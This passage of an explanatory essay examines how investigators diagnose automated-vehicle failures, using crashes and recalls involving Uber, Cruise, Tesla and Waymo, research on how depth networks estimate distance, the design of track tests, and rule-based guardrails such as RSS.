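Two other safeguards were missing. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it drove, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. The operator was looking down towards her phone. The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

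That verdict is compatible with the log. The log shows why the software made its mistake. The mistake killed someone because the operator, who was there to catch such mistakes, wasn't paying attention. Anyone who read only the probable cause could wrongly conclude that the software had worked.

### Faults that a video would not reveal

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver's car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath it.

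According to Cruise's recall filing, number 23E-086, the car registered a collision but classified it as an impact from the side, so its software pulled over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, also found that the car had misclassified the impact. A viewer might instead infer that the car had not registered hitting anyone. Better distance estimation before the crash would not have fixed a rule that moved the car after it misclassified an impact in this way.

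Hardware problems can look even more like poor perception. In October 2021, some Teslas began to give false collision warnings and brake for no reason after an update to a test version of Full Self-Driving. In its filing for recall 21V-846, which covered 11,704 cars, Tesla traced this to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer. The networks that processed video then ran less consistently than they should have and produced false velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger emergency braking.

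The velocity estimates were wrong, so "it misjudged how fast the other car was moving" would have been accurate, but it would not have identified the cause. Training the network on more video would have left the fault in place, and running the same weights on a computer that was working properly might never have reproduced it. The fault was specific to one software release and does not explain the unexpected braking by other Teslas that later prompted a federal inquiry.

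### A missing road edge and a low damage score

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. A pole is stationary, solid and easy for a person to see, so an onlooker could reasonably have suspected that the car misjudged the gap.

Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), one of the defect reports that manufacturers must submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It says that a collision could occur if all four of these conditions held:

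- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Driving software needs some such estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects like plastic bags. If the score for a pole is too low, the car may drive into it even if it has measured the distance accurately.

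None of the four conditions concerns distance. All four had to occur together, so Waymo could have prevented this crash by correcting either the map or the score. The crash is therefore poor evidence that the car generally fails to avoid poles, most of which presumably stand behind a mapped kerb.

Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected cars and revised its maps to include a hard edge between poles and the drivable surface. Making both changes is sensible for safety, since each protects against a failure of the other. But if the cars stop hitting poles, nobody can tell from that alone how much the new software contributed. The filing lists the cause of the defect as "not reported".

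### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA recorded that the car first stopped, then passed in front of the bus and down its left side, close to students who were getting off.

Waymo traced a group of such events to one software release. According to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software contained features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. These features had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the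 bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

An investigator who tested a car with the previous release would have found the same rule but not the behaviour. According to Waymo, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, and the fault came from how a new prediction interacted with an old rule. Someone who knew only that the cars passed buses might instead have looked for a failure to detect flashing lights. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

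The violations continued after Waymo assured Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. The district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after the letter. Those five may not all be evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo took until 17 November to update every car. For any violation before that date, an investigator would need to know which version the car was running.

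Later violations are harder to explain in this way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, an official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations between the update and late January, and quotes Waymo as saying that its performance had materially improved.

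One of the later events has a different explanation. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus coming the other way with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, none of them identified as a Waymo, also passed the bus.

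Without the remote-assistance record, this would look like another case of the priority-vehicle rule, since in both cases the car stops and then goes. The record makes a wrong answer from a person the most direct explanation for the second movement, but it provides little evidence about the software's perception. The car may have asked because its evidence about the signals was weak, or because Waymo requires confirmation even when that evidence is strong. The NTSB's preliminary account also does not establish what the car would have done if the agent had not replied.

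The remote agent's answer explains only what happened one morning in Austin. It does not explain the event there two days later, or the one on 25 March that prompted Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. For each of these, an investigator would have to check whether there was a remote-assistance exchange, which software version the car was running and whether it had stopped first.

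On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a recall remedy had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the query's number as RQ26006. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the software fix was complete. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

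The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November 2025, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the opening of the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, the weekly rate could have fallen by three-quarters and most incidents would still have come afterwards, even allowing for school holidays. Estimating the actual change requires the number of incidents and the number of school-bus encounters in each period. The incident numbers are not public because NHTSA withheld the total.

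Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an absence of incidents, because a citation requires someone to record the event and the authorities to act on it. The later incidents show that the correction of November 2025 did not remove every cause of the behaviour.

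### What the records leave out

Manufacturers write or supply much of this evidence. The NTSB's group for the Tempe automation report consisted of an NTSB investigator, a manager from Uber and an adviser from Volvo. Uber provided a summary of the data and a playback from the sensors, which the investigators used to build their own timeline. Such cooperation is often unavoidable because outsiders may be unable to decode proprietary logs, but it gives a company some influence over what investigators see. In its early written reports to NHTSA, Cruise did not disclose that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

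A manufacturer's account can still be right. Three days after the Katy crash, Tesla's Elluswamy posted that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, and the NTSB later reached the same conclusion from the car's data. Records are most convincing when they match evidence outside the company's control, such as the security footage in Spring or the cameras on the Austin bus.

Even an accurate and detailed log covers only what engineers chose to record. The Tempe log shows the classification at each moment, but not why the software switched from "vehicle" to "other" and back. The NTSB warns that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those it lists. Investigators could not establish whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay. In the Phoenix case, a low damage score shows the stage at which the error appeared, but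 not what about the pole caused it.

Replaying old sensor data through new software can show that the new version would have acted differently, but not which of several changes made the difference. At the NTSB's request, Uber replayed the Tempe data through a version from September 2018. It reported that the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. By then Uber had changed path prediction to keep an object's past positions, removed the one-second suppression and made other changes. Removing the suppression cannot account for the earlier braking, because the suppression only applied in an emergency. Keeping past positions would improve the predicted path, but would not by itself correct the classification from "bicycle" to pedestrian, so some other change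 probably mattered too. Uber would have had to replay the data with one change at a time to find out which.

Tests of a repaired system can also be too easy. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, when the software must react to objects farther away.

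A repair that works is therefore consistent with the proposed cause but doesn't prove it, because another change in the same release may have fixed the problem. This might have happened with Waymo's school-bus correction, which was released with other improvements to behaviour around stopped buses. A failed repair doesn't refute the diagnosis either, since the priority-vehicle rule may have caused most of the incidents in autumn 2025 and none of those in 2026. Waymo could test this by replaying each recorded encounter with the rule switched on and off and the rest of the software unchanged.

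## Testing distance estimation from outside the car

Investigators without a log of the car's distance estimates can still run experiments on a test track. To design a useful experiment, they need to know the methods for estimating distance with a camera, because each produces different errors and a well-chosen obstacle can cause one error without the others.

### Four ways to get distance from a camera

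A camera records the direction light comes from, not how far it has travelled. On a flat road, direction is enough for anything that touches the ground. Let H be the height of the camera, Z the distance to the point where an obstacle's tyres meet the road, and f the camera's focal length in pixels. The line from the camera to that point drops H metres over Z metres. In the image the point lies y pixels below the horizon, and since the triangle inside the camera has the same proportions as the one outside, y/f = H/Z. Therefore

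Z = fH/y.

An error of one pixel in y changes Z by about fH/y², or Z²/(fH), so the error grows with the square of the distance. With f = 1,400 pixels and H = 1.4 m, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 1.3 metres at 50 metres and 5.1 metres at 100 metres.

The formula also depends on the horizon's position in the image, which shifts whenever the car pitches. A pitch error of 0.1° moves the horizon by 2.4 pixels, which puts the distance estimate off by about 3 metres at 50 metres and 12 metres at 100. Braking, accelerating and bumps can all pitch a car by more than that. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) cites research that found errors above 10% even at moderate pitch angles. A change of gradient between the car and the obstacle has a similar effect.

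The size of a familiar object gives a second estimate. A vehicle of width W that spans w pixels is at a distance of fW/w. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 50 pixels at 50 metres, so a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about a metre, and pitch hardly affects it. But the method requires an accurate W. If the vehicle is 20% narrower than the system assumes, the estimate is 25% too long. Licence plates avoid this problem because their dimensions are standardised, but they are small. An American plate, about 30 cm wide, spans fewer than nine pixels at 50 metres, so a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 6 metres.

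Two cameras a distance B apart see an obstacle in slightly different positions. If the positions differ by d pixels, the obstacle is fB/d away, where f is the focal length in pixels. With 20 cm between the cameras, d is only 5.6 pixels at 50 metres, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 9 metres, so the software has to match the two images to a fraction of a pixel. Miller writes that Tesla's Hardware 4 cars have eight external cameras, three of them facing forward with different focal lengths, and that the cars estimate depth from both overlapping views and motion. He also reports Tesla's estimate that its cars can see vehicles about 250 metres ahead, but seeing a vehicle at that range is much easier than measuring how far away it is.

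A system with one camera can estimate distance from the car's own motion. If the car travels b metres towards a stationary vehicle, and the vehicle's image grows from w₁ to w₂ pixels, the remaining distance is b × w₁/(w₂ − w₁). This method requires neither the vehicle's true width nor the position of the horizon, but it takes time. According to Miller, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns used it in his automated Mercedes cars of the 1990s. The cars needed several frames to model a vehicle that had just cut in, and this delay was dangerous at motorway speeds.

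A trained network can combine all four methods in proportions that nobody specified.

### Braking without knowing the distance

A braking rule can use time to contact, which the first section derived from the growth of an obstacle's image, instead of distance. The psychologist David N. Lee argued in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* (1976) that drivers could rely on this time, which he called τ (tau). At distance Z and closing speed v, τ equals Z/v. A driver could start braking when τ falls below some value, such as three seconds.

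The same quantity can control how hard to brake. While a car brakes at a deceleration a towards a stationary obstacle, τ changes at the rate

dτ/dt = −1 + aZ/v².

The deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle is v²/(2Z). Substituting this for a gives a rate of change in τ of −½. The present braking is enough to stop short of the obstacle if τ falls by less than half a second per second, but the driver has to brake harder if it falls faster. A system could follow this rule without calculating the distance, the obstacle's size or its own speed.

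*Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* cites a survey that calls time to contact the dominant approach to collision avoidance with a single camera. The paper also gives NHTSA's threshold for a forward-collision warning as 2.4 seconds, which at 20 m/s is 48 metres from a stationary car.

A system can brake well using only τ, the time left before contact, so good braking doesn't prove that it can estimate distance. Late braking doesn't prove that it can't, since a system that waits until τ is two seconds will brake late however well it estimates distance for other purposes. If the obstacle is stationary, a system that knows its own speed can also multiply it by τ to get the distance. A track test can show which quantity governs the braking, but not that the other is absent from the network.

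### The 2019 experiments on position and size

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) investigated which of these cues four networks had learned. The networks, of which MonoDepth is the best known, estimate a depth for every pixel of a single photograph. A single photograph provides no second view and no motion, and van Dijk and de Croon expected most other cues to matter little in KITTI, the collection of road images they used. That left two cues, the height in the image of the point where an object touches the ground and the object's apparent size.

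In ordinary photographs these two cues change together. A car at twice the distance looks half as large, and its tyres are half as far below the horizon. To separate them, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into free lanes in other KITTI images, in 1,862 combinations. They then moved each pasted car from its original distance to three times that distance, in steps of a tenth, in three versions:

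| What changed with distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Position and size | Close to correct in three networks, too long in the fourth |
| Position only | Roughly correct, but slightly too long in three networks and too short in one |
| Size only | No change in any network |

They measured depth on a flat patch at the front or rear of the car, so that the car's apparent length could not influence the result. For MonoDepth, they also report that the estimates scattered more when only position changed, so size had some effect. But size alone had no effect on the average estimate in any of the four networks.

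The third result was unexpected but not obviously a mistake. A car drawn at half size, with its tyres in the original place, looks exactly like a half-size car at the original distance. A network that relies on ground contact can therefore handle vehicles of unfamiliar size, but its distance estimates depend on the camera's pitch.

Van Dijk and de Croon also tested how depth networks respond to changes in camera pitch and roll. In unmodified KITTI images, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map moved by only 0.60 pixels for each pixel that the true horizon moved. They then cropped images up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, which imitates a pitch of two to three degrees. All four networks detected the shift but underestimated it, and their estimates of the distance to obstacles changed as a result. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers only MonoDepth, van Dijk and de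 Croon report 0.71 pixels of movement per pixel of shift for the cropping test. When they tilted the images sideways by up to 10°, the networks also underestimated the roll.

A network can estimate pitch from the point where the edges of the road converge, and some evidence suggests that depth networks use that region. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) trained a second network to hide as much of each image as possible while leaving the depth estimate nearly unchanged. In driving scenes, the second network consistently kept the area around the vanishing point. In one image it kept a guard rail but hid a white line on the road, although both had strong edges.

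The 2019 tests also showed that distance estimates can depend heavily on whether the network detects an object. MonoDepth did not reliably detect a fridge or a dog pasted onto the road, and the depth map showed flat road where they stood. When van Dijk and de Croon added a black shadow underneath, both objects appeared, though the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. In another test on 60 backgrounds, an all-black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10%, relative to a realistic shape. A white edge did not work, though its contrast with the road was similar. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow under it, and MonoDepth had apparently learned to use it to detect objects. On a road, the network might therefore fail to detect a vehicle without a clear shadow, and the failure would look like a large distance error.

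These networks estimated depth and did not drive. Van Dijk and de Croon could not say whether the networks' greater reliance on position came from the type of network or from the training images, which were all taken with the camera mounted in much the same way.

### What newer networks use

Later tests found networks that used different mixtures of cues. Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the 2019 experiments on DPT, a depth network that uses the newer transformer architecture. DPT still used the ground contact point, but relied on it less than MonoDepth did, and it detected the fridge even without a shadow. Changing an object's size alone still had no effect on the distance estimate. DPT had also trained on a much larger mixture of data before KITTI, so the comparison doesn't show whether the architecture or the data caused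 these differences.

Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, took the opposite approach and removed every cue except size. They showed several networks 23,800 rendered images of black cylinders on a white background and measured a mean accuracy of about 77%. One network design did well when trained on indoor scenes but was among the worst when trained on KITTI, which suggests that the training data partly determine which cues a network learns. Before measuring accuracy, the researchers adjusted the scale and offset of each prediction to fit the true depths, which makes the 77% less impressive. If an image contains only two objects, those two adjustments can remove most of the error.

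Changing the camera's height is another test. Raising a camera moves everything on the road down in its image, so a network that has learned to convert position to distance for one height should estimate distances that are too short. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found this in simulation with GUP Net, a network that detects vehicles and their 3D positions. With the camera 0.76 metres higher than in training, its mean depth error was −0.63 metres, and with the camera 0.70 metres lower it was +0.53 metres. Its score for accurate 3D detection fell from 54% to below 10% in both cases. Supplying the true depths recovered much of the loss, so depth was the largest source of error.

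The errors are in the direction expected of a network that uses vertical position, but they are small. A network that relied on position alone and assumed a camera height of 1.4 metres when the true height was 2.16 metres would place a car 30 metres away at about 19 metres. GUP Net must have used other cues as well, unless large errors of opposite sign cancelled out in the average.

*Zoom In, Scale Out* (Noor and Arifin, 2026) tested newer networks by cropping photographs and enlarging the crops, which leaves every true distance unchanged. Depth Anything V2, a widely used network, estimated distances almost as if the camera had moved closer. In one KITTI image, its median estimate for the same points fell from 28.5 metres to 7.8 metres at three times zoom. Networks that also estimate the camera's focal length made smaller errors. Two of these, Depth Pro and DA3-Nested, made almost no errors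 when given the true focal length.

Noor and Arifin's test doesn't establish their conclusion that Depth Anything V2 judges distance mainly from how large things look. Enlarging a photograph to twice its size about its centre doubles an object's size in the image, but if the horizon is near the centre, it also doubles how far the object appears below the horizon. The distance calculated from size, fW/w, and the distance calculated from position, fH/y, therefore both halve, so the test doesn't show which cue the network uses. It does show that the network treats the camera's focal length as fixed, which is a reasonable assumption for a car whose lens never changes.

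Accuracy on ordinary road images is now good. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, count an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels have an estimate within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. By that standard, one recent network, MoGe-3, failed on 0.3% of KITTI images when it had the camera's true parameters. Across 11 network designs and seven sets of everyday scenes, 79% of the failures had the right shape but the wrong scale, which means nearly every distance in the image was too long or too short by the same factor. Jiang and colleagues found that this factor, which is k in the second section's braking rule, varies with what is in the image. Even the best of the 18 combinations they tested failed on 7.7% of images on average.

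A cause guessed by looking at a failure needs to be tested. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that guesses causes automatically, using labels such as "reflection" and "thin object", and described it in *Plausible Is Not Proven*. Its labels agreed with those of five human raters only at chance level. They also edited images to remove the supposed causes, and only one of the four edits reduced the error as expected from the label. The edits were the more useful test because they could have shown that a label was wrong. A track test applies the same idea to a whole car.

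### A crossed test on a track

Suppose a car approaches a soft replica of the rear of a stationary car, while instruments record the distance at which braking begins. The investigators vary five things:

- **Distance.** A lead car changes lane and reveals the target when it is 150 or 90 metres ahead.
- **Speed.** The car approaches at 20 or 10 m/s.
- **Target size.** The target is full size, or an exact replica at 80% scale.
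- **Ground contact.** The target's tyres and shadow are visible, or a screen 30 cm high and the colour of the road hides them. Separate runs with only the screen show whether the car brakes for that.
- **Camera pitch.** The car is level, or ballast tips its nose down by 0.5°. The software may recalibrate, so the investigators record how far the car has driven since the change.

Testers should take photographs from the camera's position to check that each change altered only the intended cue. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same precaution for rendered scenes, where size and position were measured from the finished image because perspective can make them differ from what the designer intended.

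The table gives predictions for five hypothetical cars. All of them normally start braking 64 metres from the target at 20 m/s, which the investigators consider late. The first two misjudge distance when their preferred cue is misleading, the third estimates distance accurately but has a late control rule, and the fourth brakes when τ reaches 3.2 seconds. The fifth sometimes fails to detect the target. Where the target is in view from 150 metres, braking starts at these distances:

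| Condition | Distance from ground contact | Distance from assumed width | Late control rule | Time to contact | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 m/s | 64 m | 64 m | 64 m | 64 m | 64 m in most runs; much later or never in others |
| 80% replica | 64 m | 51 m | 64 m | 64 m | Possibly more misses |
| Tyres and shadow hidden | 50 m | 64 m | 64 m | 64 m | More misses if detection relies on the shadow |
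| Nose down 0.5° | 46 m | 64 m | 64 m | 64 m | Little change |
| Standard, 10 m/s | 22 m | 22 m | 22 m | 32 m | 22 m in most runs |
| Nose down 0.5°, 10 m/s | 19 m | 22 m | 22 m | 32 m | Little change |

The numbers follow from the formulas above. A car that assumes a normal width overestimates the distance to the small replica by 25%, so it doesn't brake until it is 51 metres away. When the screen hides the lowest 30 cm of the target, the lowest visible edge is 1.1 metres below the camera instead of 1.4, and the ground-contact formula overestimates the distance by 27%. Tipping the nose down by 0.5° moves the target 12 pixels towards the assumed horizon. If the software corrected 71% of that shift, as MonoDepth did in the cropping test, braking would start at 57 metres instead of 46.

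A car that combines cues would show only part of each shift. For example, if it gave equal weight to ground contact and assumed width, it would start braking for the small replica at about 57 metres. The size of each shift therefore shows roughly how much the car relies on the corresponding cue.

Testing the combinations reveals more than changing one thing at a time. A misleading width shortens the braking distance by 20% at both speeds. A pitch error shortens it by 28% at 20 m/s but by only 12% at 10 m/s, because braking from the lower speed starts closer to the target, where a one-pixel error changes the distance estimate less. An investigator who tested pitch only at low speed could easily miss the effect.

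Varying the reveal distance separates slow detection from late braking. A car that waits for a certain distance or time to contact starts braking at the same point whether the target appears at 150 metres or 90. But a car that takes two and a half seconds to detect the target travels 50 metres in that time at 20 m/s. This delay makes no difference if the target appears at 150 metres, but if it appears at 90, the car cannot begin braking until it is 40 metres away.

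Varying only the speed gives weaker evidence that a car uses time to contact than the table suggests. A car that estimates distance perfectly and starts braking when the distance in metres is 3.2 times its speed in m/s would also start at 32 metres from 10 m/s. A better test is a target that slowly narrows as the car approaches. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the target shrinks by 5% a second and is at its normal width when the car is 64 metres away. Its image then grows more slowly than that of a rigid target, so a car that uses this growth to calculate τ would not brake until about 55 metres, while a car that judges distance from where the target meets the ground would still start at 64.

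This design cannot distinguish a control rule that brakes late from a distance estimate that is too long by the same factor in every condition, for the reason given in the second section. If none of the changes moves the braking point, the investigators can rule out heavy reliance on any one of the misleading cues, but not a constant error in scale. To rule that out, they would need a documented change to the control rule or access to the car's internal values. If the nose-down car brakes late, this shows that pitch affects its distance estimate, but not that pitch caused a particular crash, unless the car was pitched by a similar amount at the time.

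### How many runs are enough

Five factors at two levels each make 32 combinations, so two runs of each make 64. Every run counts towards every comparison. For example, half the runs use the small replica and half the full-size one, and the other factors are balanced within each half. If the start of braking varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the standard error of the difference between two halves is 5 × √(1/32 + 1/32), or 1.25 metres. The test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true average shift of 3.5 metres at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many runs. The investigators should measure the actual variation in a pilot test. They should also run the combinations in random order, so that the effects of changing light or warming brakes aren't mistaken for an effect of target size.

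Estimating how often a car fails altogether takes far more runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

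The testable claim in the first section was that a system estimates distance to within 10% in 95 out of 100 trials. To support it with 95% confidence, investigators need 59 successful runs in a row, or 93 runs in total if one fails. They also need a way to measure the estimate itself, because 59 good stops would only support a claim about stopping.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Fifty-nine runs in one car on one afternoon share the same camera calibration, weather and target, so they are weak evidence about how another car would perform in winter. A software update may change the failure rate, in which case the earlier runs can't be used to estimate the new one. No practical number of track runs can confirm that a fleet mishandles only one stop in 100,000. For rates that low, investigators have to rely on records from ordinary driving.

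### The painted wall

In March 2025 the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober published *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?*, a video in which a Tesla Model Y drives at about 40 mph (18 m/s) through a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road beyond it. A Lexus with a prototype lidar system stops in front of the wall. Many viewers took this as proof that Teslas cannot estimate distance using cameras.

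Rober was using Autopilot, not the newer Full Self-Driving (FSD), which ran different software, so the result does not show what FSD would have done. The comparison with the Lexus doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor either, because the two cars also differed in software, brakes and the rules for when to brake.

Viewers then noticed that Autopilot appeared to switch off just before the impact. Rober published unedited footage, which showed it engaged on the approach and disengaged less than a second before the car reached the wall. Even with nearly full braking, at 7.7 m/s², a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 mph, so it would have had to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before impact. If Autopilot was engaged until the last second, it was already too late to stop when it disengaged. The footage doesn't show why it disengaged. The driver may have moved the wheel, or the software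 may have switched itself off when it finally detected a problem. A vehicle log would help distinguish these explanations and would also show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with FSD. His Model Y, which had Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer, did not stop for the wall, and he had to brake. A Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 did stop. The two vehicles differed in their computers, cameras and camera heights, and they ran different software, since Tesla was then offering its latest version of FSD only for Hardware 4. Any of these differences could explain why only the Cybertruck stopped, although some viewers concluded that Tesla had solved the problem. Paul also built his own wall, so his tests are not exact repeats of Rober's.

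With so few runs, chance could also explain the difference between the vehicles' results. At 95% confidence, a single failed run is compatible with any failure rate above 5%, and a single successful run with any rate below 95%. If two vehicles each had a 50% failure rate and were run once, their results would differ half the time.

Painted scenes fool depth networks, so a learned driving system could plausibly misjudge its distance from one. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes in which something flat looks three-dimensional, and found that leading methods made serious errors whether they used one image, a stereo pair or several views. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) describes a similar collection of 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements, about 40% of them on pedestrian walkways. Neither collection tests a car's braking.

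A moving car has information that a single photograph lacks. Suppose a tree painted on a wall looks 300 metres away when the car is 60 metres from the wall. When the car is 30 metres from the wall, the painted tree will look twice as large, while a real tree would look only 11% larger. A system that used time to contact for the whole scene could detect the wall from this difference. If a car drives into the wall with its automation engaged, the system either did not extract that information or did not act on it.

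A controlled repeat would use one car with one software version, and alternate between the painted wall and an otherwise identical plain grey one. Investigators would record the driving mode, the pedal inputs and the moment of any disengagement. If the car reliably stopped for the grey wall but not for the painted one, the picture would be the cause. The car would still have failed to detect the wall, since it would have treated it as open road. The test would not show how accurately the car estimates the distance to an ordinary stopped vehicle that it has detected.

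## Testing whether a rule or guardrail produced the behaviour

A track test can show which features of a scene make a car brake, but not whether the driving model or a guardrail applied the brakes. A guardrail can veto the model's plan, for example by forbidding a turn the model proposes into an open gap at a red light. It can cap speed or acceleration and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. It can substitute a fallback plan, such as a slow stop in the lane. It can also hold back braking, as Uber's one-second action suppression did in Tempe, so that false alarms don't cause emergency stops.

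A rule or guardrail can make a car's perception look poor. The car can seem to have missed a gap in traffic when a guardrail vetoed the turn, or an obstacle when a guardrail suppressed braking.

### Two sets of driving software in one Mercedes

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned end-to-end model does the core driving while a parallel, rule-based "classical safety stack" adds guardrails, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the car's driver-assistance software. The classical stack is modular, so engineers can verify each component against established safety standards. In The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), NVIDIA's Xinzhou Wu explains that the car compares the two stacks' paths at every frame to make sure the model's path is safe.

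The writer Ksenia Se reports an example from a conversation with Ali Kani of NVIDIA during a drive through San Francisco. At a junction with a "no right on red" sign, the model might find a gap in traffic and propose to turn. The classical stack enforces the sign by blocking the turn.

The sources are less clear about what happens when the two stacks disagree about something subtler. Wu describes a check on the model's path. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a second-hand report of a demonstration, says the car chooses the safer and more comfortable of two paths, usually the model's. If the classical stack only vetoes, the car follows the model's path unless something has triggered a veto, but if the car chooses between paths, it could be following the classical one at any moment.

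NVIDIA also describes the classical stack as providing redundancy in both sensing and planning. The stack may therefore act on its own estimate of a distance. If it does, finding an accurate estimate inside the learned model would not explain why the car braked.

A guardrail can be learned instead of written as rules. The layer that checks paths in Waymo's cars is AI-based, and Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding good outcomes. An investigator who traces an abrupt stop to that layer still has to find out whether a fixed limit or a learned judgement caused the stop.

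### Braking for a correctly measured gap

The best-known written rules for safe driving are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Mobileye's *Compound AI* describes RSS as encoding safety principles that the company's software doesn't need to learn.

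One of the rules sets a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. The gap has to be long enough for the rear car to avoid a collision even if the front car brakes suddenly and the rear car reacts late:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where

- v is the rear car's speed and u the front car's speed;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
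- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- B is the hardest the rule assumes the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, pessimistically assuming that it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap required. If the total is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

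Now suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s pulls in 35 metres ahead, and the rear car measures the gap perfectly. The gap is shorter than required, so after its response time the rear car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is long enough again. The required gap shrinks quickly as the rear car slows, so if it held its speed while responding, it would brake for only about a quarter of a second and lose about 1 m/s. Its passengers would feel the car brake sharply even though the one in front was well ahead and not slowing down, and they might conclude that the software had underestimated the gap.

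They could be right about a different car, one with B = 6 m/s². Its minimum gap is 32 metres, so it would brake at 35 metres only if it underestimated the gap by about 9%.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. A high B protects against more cases but makes driving very defensive. If B were infinite, the rule would treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would grow to 65 metres. They argue that regulators should set such values, because each is an assumption that society allows drivers to make about one another.

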